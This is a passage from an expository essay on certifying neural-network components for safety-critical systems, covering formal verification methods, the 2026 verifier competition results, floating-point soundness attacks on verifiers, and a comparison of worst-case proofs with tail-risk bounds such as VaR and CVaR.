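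Splitting the input range removes part of this error. If $x_2$ is between 0 and 1, then $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 2 and $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 1, so $y \le 3$. If $x_2$ is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap and the bound is again 3. The two halves cover every input, so these bounds prove the property. The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever $x_1 = 1$.

Linear bound propagation gets the same result without a split, by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If the number $z$ entering a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below a straight line:

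$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the right-hand side is $1 + z/2$. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

$$y \le 1 + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} = 2 + x_1 \le 3.$$

The input $x_2$ cancels, which could not happen under interval propagation because that method had already discarded the connection between the neurons. A ReLU also needs a lower bound, and any line $az$ with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1 is valid. In a deep network the choice of slope affects all later bounds, so α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final result. The α in its name refers to this adjustment.

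Suppose the requirement were stricter, $y \le 2$. The linear bound of 3 is then inconclusive, so the verifier uses branch-and-bound, which divides the problem into cases and drops each one once a quickly computed bound proves that the requirement holds there. The verifier first divides by the state of the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, only the second contributes, and $y$ is at most 2. If it is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also divides by the state of the second neuron. If both are active, $y = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is also at most 2. The verifier checks three cases rather than all four combinations of neuron states, because the case with the first neuron inactive needs no further division. In a large network, such savings can determine whether the verifier finishes.

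Other verifiers pass an exact description of the network to a general-purpose solver. In integer programming, a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 records whether a neuron is active, and its output $h$ has to satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, these conditions force $h = z$, and if $a = 0$, they force $h = 0$. Maximising $h_1 + h_2$ under these conditions gives exactly 2. If $a$ can also take fractional values, the problem becomes much easier to solve, but the maximum rises to 3, the same as the linear bound.

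Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the other exact method, combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. An SMT solver takes the network's equations and the negation of the property, here $y > 3$, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all. Each ReLU is an either-or condition, and the solver tries both cases when necessary. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, also records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it.

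### Up to 2ⁿ cases

A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ activation patterns, meaning combinations of active and inactive neurons. Within one pattern the network is linear, and a computer can find its maximum quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs may have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns, too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly, or established that none exists, would also solve a great many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The proof shows that a network can express any such formula. Let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" then becomes

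$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b),$$

which is 0 if the condition fails and 1 otherwise. Inputs between 0 and 1 have no logical meaning, and the expression $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ detects them, because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A network built from these pieces has a counterexample to a suitable property exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula.

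NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The 2026 contest included 100 networks built from random formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them. But the theorem means that no verifier is guaranteed to finish in reasonable time on every network a supplier might deliver, unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

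### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known proofs about learned components concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers trained 45 networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that a network must not indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

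The properties cover whole regions of the input space. In 2017, checking them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per task. The 186 tasks covered four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools solved every task, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

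A quarter of the properties are therefore false for these networks, which testers might or might not have noticed. A counterexample does not necessarily mean a collision, because each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, and the network issues new advice as the encounter continues. The proofs have the same limitation, since safe advice at every moment does not by itself establish that the aircraft stay apart.

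### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Ladner and colleagues ran the 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the contest's main track, grouped into 24 benchmarks. A task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Each team chose among cloud computers of similar cost, and a benchmark's time limits normally total at most six hours. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an unanswered task earns zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 and the others a proportional score, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counts as much as one with 1,080.

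α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, the French tool PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. It had also won the year before, when only seven tools competed, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of all tasks came from one benchmark of very small networks that classify sentences, and without that benchmark the share falls to 91%.

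The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks. "No answer" covers tasks where it ran out of time or stopped without a verdict.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Tasks | Proved | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
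| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014, is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for that network. Some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons in a known state. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, combine their inputs in ways that are hard to approximate with straight lines. The ones in the contest had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues put the limit of approximate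 methods at about 10,000 neurons. The VGGNet-16 result far exceeds that limit, but it covers only 18 selected properties of one network.

No tool proved any of the 45 properties for the networks that recognise German road signs, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 to save computing power. The properties allow small changes to every pixel, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them. A counterexample is a definite answer, but a manufacturer would have received no certificate.

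The percentages depend on how the designers selected the tasks. For CIFAR-100 they removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the 64% proved understates the share of CIFAR-100 images that are provable. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and developers could adapt their tools to all of them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would. The tests included 25 ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 100 images for each network. At least one of three tools that run on graphics processors solved 2,364 of these 2,500 tasks, but only 1,048 were solved by all three, so an assessor who picks one tool may miss answers that another would give. Of the 2,364 answers, 102 were proofs and the rest were counterexamples.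 The tools König tested date from 2021 and 2022. Current ones are stronger, but the 2026 results still show a gap between tools.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that the organisers marked wrong, 86 of them on the sentence benchmark, where the penalties cancelled the points for 963 correct answers. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. But the designers of that benchmark had removed nearly all the tasks with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its vision transformer result needs independent confirmation.

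One entrant, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box, samples inputs evenly, and searches for the largest and smallest outputs. If these stay within the requirement, it reports that the property holds, though its developer admits this is not a proof. It answered 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks without an error. On a benchmark of networks that generate road images, it gave two wrong answers out of 21 and found 10 counterexamples, while the two leading verifiers found 12.

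### Networks in a control loop

A controller's output changes the situation it faces next, so a proof about a single output is not enough. Verifiers for such systems use reachability analysis. They start from a set of possible states, compute a range of commands the network might give, and then compute a set containing every state the system could reach by the next command. They repeat this from each new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period analyzed. Each set is slightly larger than it needs to be, and the excess carries over into the next step, so after many steps the sets may be too large to prove anything.

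Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools for this purpose on 12 benchmarks. The organisers deliberately do not rank the tools. One of the benchmarks is an adaptive cruise control with a network of five layers of 20 neurons. It drives at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, when that car starts to slow down. The tool must prove that for the next five seconds, or 50 commands, the distance stays above

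$$D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4\,v,$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car behind in metres per second. At 30 metres per second, that is 52 metres.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, addresses the question that the ACAS Xu proofs left open. Every second, it advises a pilot whether to climb or descend, using one of nine networks depending on the advice it gave a second earlier. The aircraft must never come within both 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The analysis must also account for the pilot's choice among several accelerations that comply with the advice.

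A proof of this kind is more useful to a certifier than one about local robustness, because it concerns the distance between cars or aircraft, which is what people care about. But the networks are tiny, and they receive exact distances and speeds rather than the camera images a real car would have. The starting conditions are also narrow. In the cruise control benchmark, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second, and the lead car always brakes the same way. The proof also covers only the benchmark's equations. The result from immrax, one of the four tools, applies to a slightly different system, because immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, whereas the benchmark's controller does so ten times a second.

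### Proofs about real numbers and networks on real computers

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, so the rounding in a deployed network can hide a fault from them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits.

The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$ exactly and rounds it to $2^{24}$. Computing $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right therefore gives 0 in this format, but the correct answer, 1, in the 64-bit format. The order matters too, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 in both formats. Szász and colleagues added a neuron that computes such a sum to a network that reads handwritten digits, and used the result to switch the network between right and wrong answers. With the same weights, one of these networks classified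 98.11% of the test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and even how many images the computer processes together. A second network, sensitive to this order, was wrong on nearly every image when a graphics processor processed them one at a time, but right on 98% when the same processor processed them in batches of ten.

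Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on such networks to seek proofs of robustness on 100 images. None detected the fault that depended on the number format. Szász and colleagues also built three faults that depended on the order of additions. All eight verifiers detected the easiest. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono also detected the next, but MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN (part of the current contest winner) missed it. All eight missed the hardest, though that fault did not appear in any computing environment the researchers tried.

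These networks were built to deceive, so the experiment does not show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary ones. In the two-neuron network, rounding errors are around a ten-millionth, far too small to push the output from its true maximum of 2 past the proved limit of 3. The result does weaken the claim that proofs hold against an adversary, because certifiers have to consider untrustworthy suppliers, who could build deceptive networks.

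One remedy is to verify the network as the car will run it. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is sound for a deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, number format and rounding rules as that network. This requires a computer that always adds in the same order, which many graphics processors do not. Szász and colleagues know of no sound verifier for computers whose order varies. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have known limits. In either case the certificate covers the network together with a particular computer and its software, so a new processor requires a new proof.

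The contest's stricter rules on counterexamples also concern rounding. The organisers now run each counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the input satisfies the specification exactly but the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. The organisers can therefore credit both a proof and a counterexample for the same task. On a benchmark of 50 cruise control tasks, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and two other tools for 17 counterexamples each, so this happened on at least one task. The new rules do not address the attack that Szász and colleagues describe, in which the proof is correct for real numbers but wrong for the computer in use.

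### The charge of conservatism

The most practical objection to worst-case guarantees is that the set of inputs is either too wide or too narrow. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If it must stop at least 3 metres from a pedestrian, it fails whenever one steps out less than 15 metres ahead, however good the braking component is. Pedestrians sometimes step out from behind parked vans at 10 metres. If $X$ includes such encounters, the verifier will correctly report a counterexample for every possible component, so the result cannot distinguish a good one from a bad one. The cruise control requirement has the same problem, since a car that cuts in 40 metres ahead breaks the 52-metre rule before the controller can act.

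Removing these encounters from $X$ makes a proof possible, but they are among the most dangerous on the road. A set chosen because verifiers can handle it may leave out nearly all the inputs that matter. One contest benchmark tests whether indoor robots can recognise objects while their camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but these cover only movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera shakes far more than that when the robot drives over carpet.

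A manufacturer who widens the set also has to accept a less accurate component, because a network usually has to be trained for provability. Ladner and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 2/255 per pixel classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%.

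Supporters can reply by changing the requirement. Instead of requiring a car to always stop in time, which no car can do, they can require it to brake fully from the moment the pedestrian becomes visible, or to do as well as the best possible controller. A proof over all encounters then makes sense again. The specification is harder to write, though, because someone has to define "visible" for a camera or calculate what the best controller would have achieved.

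Worst-case guarantees can also make their assumptions about other people explicit, so everyone can see what the guarantee depends on. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out rules under which a car never causes a collision as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits, for example on how hard they brake. How much this guarantee is worth depends on how often people break those limits, which no proof over a set can establish.

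## The case for tail-risk bounds

How often road users break such limits is a statistical question, and supporters of tail-risk bounds see the component's own safety as one too. They argue that no worst-case proof is available for the component, and that society already accepts some risk from other safety-critical parts. In their view, the measure of risk has to cover the tail because an average can hide rare, severe failures, and an assessor can bound the tail from sample runs without examining the component's internals. They conclude that such a bound is the strongest claim anyone can make about the component.

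Few authors defend every step of this argument. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, show how to bound the VaR of a system they can only run, and argue that engineers who allow for risk when designing a controller should also do so when verifying it. Lindemann and colleagues expect failures to become rarer as the technology improves, but think that even rare ones will hold back adoption unless someone assesses the risk rigorously. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, claim that any rational measure of a robot's risk satisfies six axioms. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, makes the most cautious case. It claims only that tests can support an upper bound on the failure probability under stated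 assumptions.

### Components without a worst-case proof

*Assured Autonomy* (2020) attributes the limited impact of formal methods on autonomous systems to unpredictable surroundings, complex learned components and unclear requirements. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and networks like those in ACAS Xu are no longer too complex for them. Formal methods remain limited for networks that interpret camera images and for any component whose weights the assessor cannot get.

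Some requirements, such as always stopping in time for a pedestrian, are impossible for any component to meet, so no future tool will prove that a component meets them. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. In their 2024 survey, Akella and colleagues similarly note that a rescue robot that plans for the worst case may find no acceptable path through rubble.

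Opponents can answer that a missing proof is often the developer's choice. A smaller network or one with simpler inputs might have allowed a proof, and a supplier who withholds the weights could run a verifier privately. If regulators accept a statistical bound whenever a proof is missing, suppliers have little reason to build components that can be verified. A regulator could avoid this by accepting a bound only where the supplier shows that a proof is infeasible. The argument for bounds would then apply to fewer components, but it would still hold for those.

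### Accepted risk in other parts

Engineers already certify many parts with a known chance of failure. IEC 61508 grades safety functions that operate only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, by their probability of failure on demand. The lowest grade allows up to one failure in 10 demands, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. Rules for large passenger aircraft allow catastrophic failure conditions if each is expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year.

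These precedents fit a learned component imperfectly. The failure rates in such standards mostly describe hardware that fails at random. A programming error is present from the first day and recurs whenever the same conditions do, so for software the standards call for a disciplined development process instead of a measured failure rate. Supporters of tail-risk bounds can reply that the randomness comes from what happens on the road. The braking network may respond identically to identical inputs, but nobody knows which situation it will encounter next, so its failure probability is as well defined as a relay's.

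That reply leaves out a difference between one component and a fleet. Brakes on 100,000 cars wear out on different days, but if those cars all run the same network, they may all fail on the first morning of an unfamiliar kind of fog. The expected number of failures over a year could be the same in both cases, but the network failures would happen all at once. An assessor can account for this by treating a day's driving by the whole fleet as one run and adding up the losses, though there are far fewer days to sample than encounters.

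Precedent also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Tolerated rates differ by many orders of magnitude because the consequences differ, and the people at risk may or may not benefit from the activity. Precedent shows at most that a component's failure probability needn't be zero.

### Rare failures behind a good average

Akella and colleagues describe a case study in which two neural networks each steered a simulated car through a left turn 1,000 times, with random starting positions and noise in the controls. One network had learned by imitation, while the other used a control barrier function, a formula meant to keep the car within a safe region. The car had to stay in the lane, and a positive loss means it left.

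| | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (upper bound) | −0.248 | −0.375 |
| Runs that stayed in the lane | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| 95% VaR (upper bound) | 0.462 | 1.125 |
| 85% CVaR (upper bound) | 1.436 | 1.818 |

The barrier controller had a better average than the imitation controller but left the lane more than five times as often. Most of its problems came early in the turn. From the tenth second onwards, its bound on the 95% VaR was −0.794, against 0.462 for the imitation controller. The bounds are also cautious. The imitation controller stayed in the lane in 97.5% of runs, so its sample 95% VaR cannot be above zero. Its bound is above zero because it allows for an unrepresentative sample.

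This example is good evidence against relying on the mean, but weaker evidence for VaR or CVaR, because counting failures would also have ranked the controllers correctly. A second requirement, about steering back in the right direction, supports them better. Both controllers met it in every run, yet their 95% VaR bounds were −0.13 for imitation and −0.32 for the barrier function, so the barrier controller had a larger margin. Lindemann and colleagues consider this margin important because failures often come from disturbances or modelling errors that a small margin could not absorb.

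A defender of averages could instead change the loss function to penalise large failures more heavily. If an overshoot of 20 metres counts as a loss of 20,000, even one such failure in 1,000 encounters dominates the mean. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this soon becomes "cost function hacking" and can make a robot behave irrationally. They also point out that expected utility theory does not capture people's dislike of unknown probabilities.

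CVaR also averages losses, so it still requires choosing a scale for them. An overshoot of 20 metres is not simply 20 times as bad as missing the required gap by 1 metre, which hurts nobody. Majumdar and Pavone therefore require all costs to be expressed in money. A failure probability needs no such conversion, since it depends only on whether the loss exceeds zero.

### Which measure of the tail

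*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) sets out four conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk. Let $\rho$ be the measure and $X$ and $Y$ be two random losses.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $X \le Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ | Losing less in every case is never riskier |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ | A fixed extra loss raises the risk by that amount |
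| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(kX) = k\,\rho(X)$ for $k \ge 0$ | Scaling all losses scales the risk equally |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ | A combined risk is at most the sum of the separate risks |

A measure that satisfies all four is coherent. Many familiar measures are not coherent, including the mean plus the variance, which is common in robotics. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's loss is never higher than the second's, but its score is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, while the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. A robot that minimised this score would choose the second controller, because its losses vary less.

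VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity. Suppose two independent parts each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing. Each part has no loss in 96% of runs, so its 95% VaR is 0. Together they have no loss with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, lose 100 with probability 0.0768, and lose 200 with probability 0.0016. Because 0.9216 is below 0.95, the 95% VaR of their total loss is 100, although their separate VaRs add up to 0.

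The worst 5% of runs for one part consist of the 4% that lose 100 and another 1% that lose nothing, so its 95% CVaR is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the sum, the worst 5% contain all the losses of 200 and enough losses of 100 to make up the rest:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(X+Y) = \frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2.$$

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160, as subadditivity requires. An assessor who prefers VaR can avoid this problem by testing each part at 97.5%, since two failure probabilities of at most 2.5% sum to at most 5%. At that level each part has a VaR of 100 and fails.

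Majumdar and Pavone adapt the theory to robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency, which demands a deposit to cover whatever costs a robot may cause. The risk is the size of the deposit. Subadditivity means that an owner of two robots never has to deposit more than two separate owners would, since both robots are unlikely to fail at once. Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms to the theory's four. Comonotone additivity gives no such discount when two losses always rise and fall together, and law invariance makes the risk depend only on how likely each size of loss is. The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone also cite a theorem that every measure satisfying all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different risk levels, so an agency could combine several levels instead of choosing one.

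Majumdar and Pavone also give a starker example against VaR. In the worst 20% of runs, one controller has a loss of 3 and another has a loss of 10 billion. In the next 40%, their losses are 2 and 1.99. The 70% VaR depends only on that 40%, so the second controller ranks better. The 70% CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. They report that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

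Banking is only a partial precedent, because a gain on one asset can offset a loss on another, whereas a pedestrian hit by one car gains nothing when a second car stops early. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity suits every task. Their example is a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning its torso and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't perform the two tasks separately, so the sum of their separate risks has no clear meaning.

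CVaR also has a weakness that VaR lacks. A component can meet a CVaR limit under each of two conditions but exceed it overall. Suppose that half of all encounters happen by day, always with a loss of 0. The other half happen at night, with a loss of 3 in a quarter of cases and −3 in the rest. The 50% CVaR is 0 by day and also 0 at night, because the worst half of the night encounters contains equal numbers of 3s and −3s. But the worst half of all encounters consists of the one-eighth with a loss of 3 and three-eighths with a loss of 0, which gives a CVaR of 0.75. A limit on the failure probability avoids this problem, since a component that fails in at most 1% of encounters under each condition fails in at most 1% under any mixture. Majumdar and Pavone find a similar inconsistency when a robot reassesses its risk during a task. They remove it by applying a risk measure step by step, but admit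 that the result is harder to interpret.

In their survey, Akella and colleagues still call the choice of measure an open question. A bound on the failure probability is enough when all failures are about equally serious, and it doesn't require a scale of harm. To distinguish components like A and B, the assessor also needs CVaR, preferably with any safety margin counted as zero loss and a small positive limit on its value.

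### Bounds without opening the box

The statistical step needs few assumptions about the component. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames show that the largest loss in a random sample is an upper bound on the VaR, with a confidence that depends on the risk level and the number of runs. This holds for components of any size and losses with any distribution. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) also separates building from certifying. It tests each candidate controller on fresh samples and accounts for the number of attempts, so the certificate remains valid even if the model used to design the controller fits badly.

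For CVaR, the assessor needs to know one thing that sampling can't reveal. Suppose that encounters with a loss of $M$ occur with a tiny probability $\eta$. If $\eta$ is small enough, the sample will almost certainly contain none of them, but they add roughly

$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\alpha}$$

to the CVaR, and this has no limit if $M$ has none. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, therefore assume a known upper limit on the loss. Physics can often supply one, since a car at 50 km/h can overshoot only so far in the few seconds that a run lasts. Otherwise the specification can count every overshoot beyond 30 metres as 30, at the cost of treating all the worst accidents alike.

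Sampling also works only if the assessor sees the outcomes. On public roads, a safety driver may take over just before the car would have failed, which hides what the component would have done. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies such data and proves a limit on how well anyone can learn a predictor with low tail risk from it. In the proof's construction, only the visible outcomes in the tail carry information. With 10,000 cases, a tail of 1% and half the outcomes visible, about 50 cases are informative.

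Other methods replace one assumption with another. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR by using test cases to adjust a setting of the component, such as an alarm threshold. Its guarantee requires that moving the setting in one direction never increases the loss. It also requires the test cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A gradual change in traffic would violate this.

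The main objection to bounding the tail from samples is that testers may sample the wrong conditions, or may need more runs than they can carry out. DNV accepts that its bounds depend on a realistic simulator and an appropriate operating distribution, but argues that conditional evidence is still valuable if the assumptions are explicit, because others can then challenge and update them.

Whether such a bound is the strongest available claim depends on the assessor's access to the component. An assessor who can only query it cannot rule out a failure between the tested inputs without assuming something about how fast the loss changes. An assessor who has the weights can sometimes prove more. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses the weights to prove a limit on CVaR that holds for every input distribution with a given mean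 and covariance. The method describes each activation function with quadratic inequalities and combines them with the safety requirement in a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably at moderate sizes.

Covering so many distributions makes the result cautious. Applying the same idea directly to a loss with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a worst-case CVaR of

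$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

At 99%, the square root is about 9.95. The result is −1.05 for component A, whose actual CVaR is −1.7, and 4.9 for component B, whose actual CVaR is 0.2. Kishida's guarantee also depends on knowing the mean and covariance, which usually come from data. Kishida recommends checking the outcome against the CVaR of data left out of the analysis.

Even the best bound anyone can obtain may be too weak. If it is one failure in 1,000 encounters and the application needs one in a million, the regulator should reject the component. Supporters can accept this, since a numerical bound shows the regulator how far the evidence falls short. But their argument then justifies using numerical bounds in certificates without showing that any particular component deserves a certificate.

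### A scale from the average to the worst case

At a risk level of α = 0, the tail contains every encounter, so CVaR equals the mean. As α approaches 1, the tail shrinks to the worst encounters. The table shows this for components A and B, each of which has a loss of −2 in 999 of 1,000 encounters.

| Risk level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | −1.997 | −1.978 |
| 90% | −1.97 | −1.78 |
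| 99% | −1.7 | 0.2 |
| 99.5% | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| 99.8% | −0.5 | 9 |
| 99.9% and above | 1 | 20 |

If the limit is zero, B passes at every level up to 98.9%, and A passes up to 99.85%. Above 99.85%, both fail, as they would under a worst-case guarantee. Majumdar and Pavone describe the mean as risk-neutral and the worst case as extremely risk-averse, which suggests that supporters of tail-risk bounds and of worst-case guarantees are choosing different points on one scale of risk aversion.

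Roboticists already use this scale. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels and caves, a team used CVaR to decide which ground its robots could cross. In its simulations, higher risk levels led to longer, safer routes. The software could also lower the level when a robot found no acceptable path. That makes sense for a robot that would otherwise be stuck, but a certifier could not let an applicant lower the level whenever a component failed the test.

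The scale stops just short of a worst-case guarantee. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the essential supremum of the loss, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. A worst-case guarantee bounds the supremum over all encounters, including those with probability zero. The difference seems trivial for one exact position of a pedestrian among infinitely many. But if the profile leaves out electric scooters altogether, CVaR omits every failure that involves one, whatever the risk level, while a proof over a set that includes scooters covers those failures.

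CVaR risk levels are also poorly suited to adversaries. The 99% CVaR covers any profile that makes no encounter more than 100 times as frequent. An attacker who can produce a one-in-a-billion encounter at will makes it a billion times as frequent. Covering that attacker would require a risk level of 99.9999999%, whereas a worst-case guarantee holds however often the encounter occurs.

Finally, every point on the scale below the worst case requires a probability distribution. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues observe in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) that estimates of this distribution are least reliable in the tail, where CVaR depends on them most. They train classifiers to predict a set of plausible distributions instead of one. Their decision rule has one setting for how far into the tail to go and another for how many distributions to treat as plausible.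 Depending on the settings, it minimises the average loss under a single estimate, the worst loss over all outcomes, or something in between. Their work concerns predictions, not certificates, but an assessor must likewise decide how much of the tail to cover and how many operational profiles to allow for.

### Who bears the remaining risk

Overall risk can be low even when the same few people bear all of it. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves someone in a wheelchair and that component B fails in exactly these encounters. Its failure probability is still 0.001 and its 99% CVaR is still 0.2, just as if the failures were spread randomly across pedestrians. For a wheelchair user, however, the failure probability is 1. A law-invariant risk measure cannot reflect this difference, because it depends only on the distribution of losses. On this objection, law invariance, which Majumdar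 and Pavone present as a condition of rationality, is a moral mistake.

The 99% CVaR covers profiles that make encounters up to 100 times as frequent, so it is at least as high as the average loss of any group involved in at least 1% of encounters. Limiting it therefore limits the average loss of every such group, including groups that nobody identified in advance. Wheelchair users are involved in only 0.1% of encounters, so the 99% CVaR does not guarantee them this protection. The 99.9% CVaR does cover them. It is 20, which equals their average loss.

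Assessors who know which groups to worry about can issue a separate bound for each. A simulator can stage encounters with wheelchair users directly, whereas random sampling would need about 1,000 times as many runs because it would include them so rarely. *Fairness Risk Measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) takes a related approach to training. It applies a measure such as CVaR to the average loss of each group, which penalises a component that does badly for a few groups. Both methods depend on the list of groups, so they can miss a component that works well for wheelchair users and well at night, but badly for wheelchair users at night.

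Supporters of worst-case guarantees can correctly say that a proof protects every person in the stated set equally, but whoever chooses the set can leave out wheelchair users, and verification will not reveal the omission. Defenders of tail-risk bounds sometimes appeal to overall benefit instead, since a component that fails in one encounter in 1,000 may still be much safer than human drivers. This argument is persuasive only if wheelchair users are themselves safer than before. If they are not, others gain at their expense. The British guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year is a precedent for refusing that exchange, because it applies to each person separately.

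## How a tail-risk bound is computed from samples

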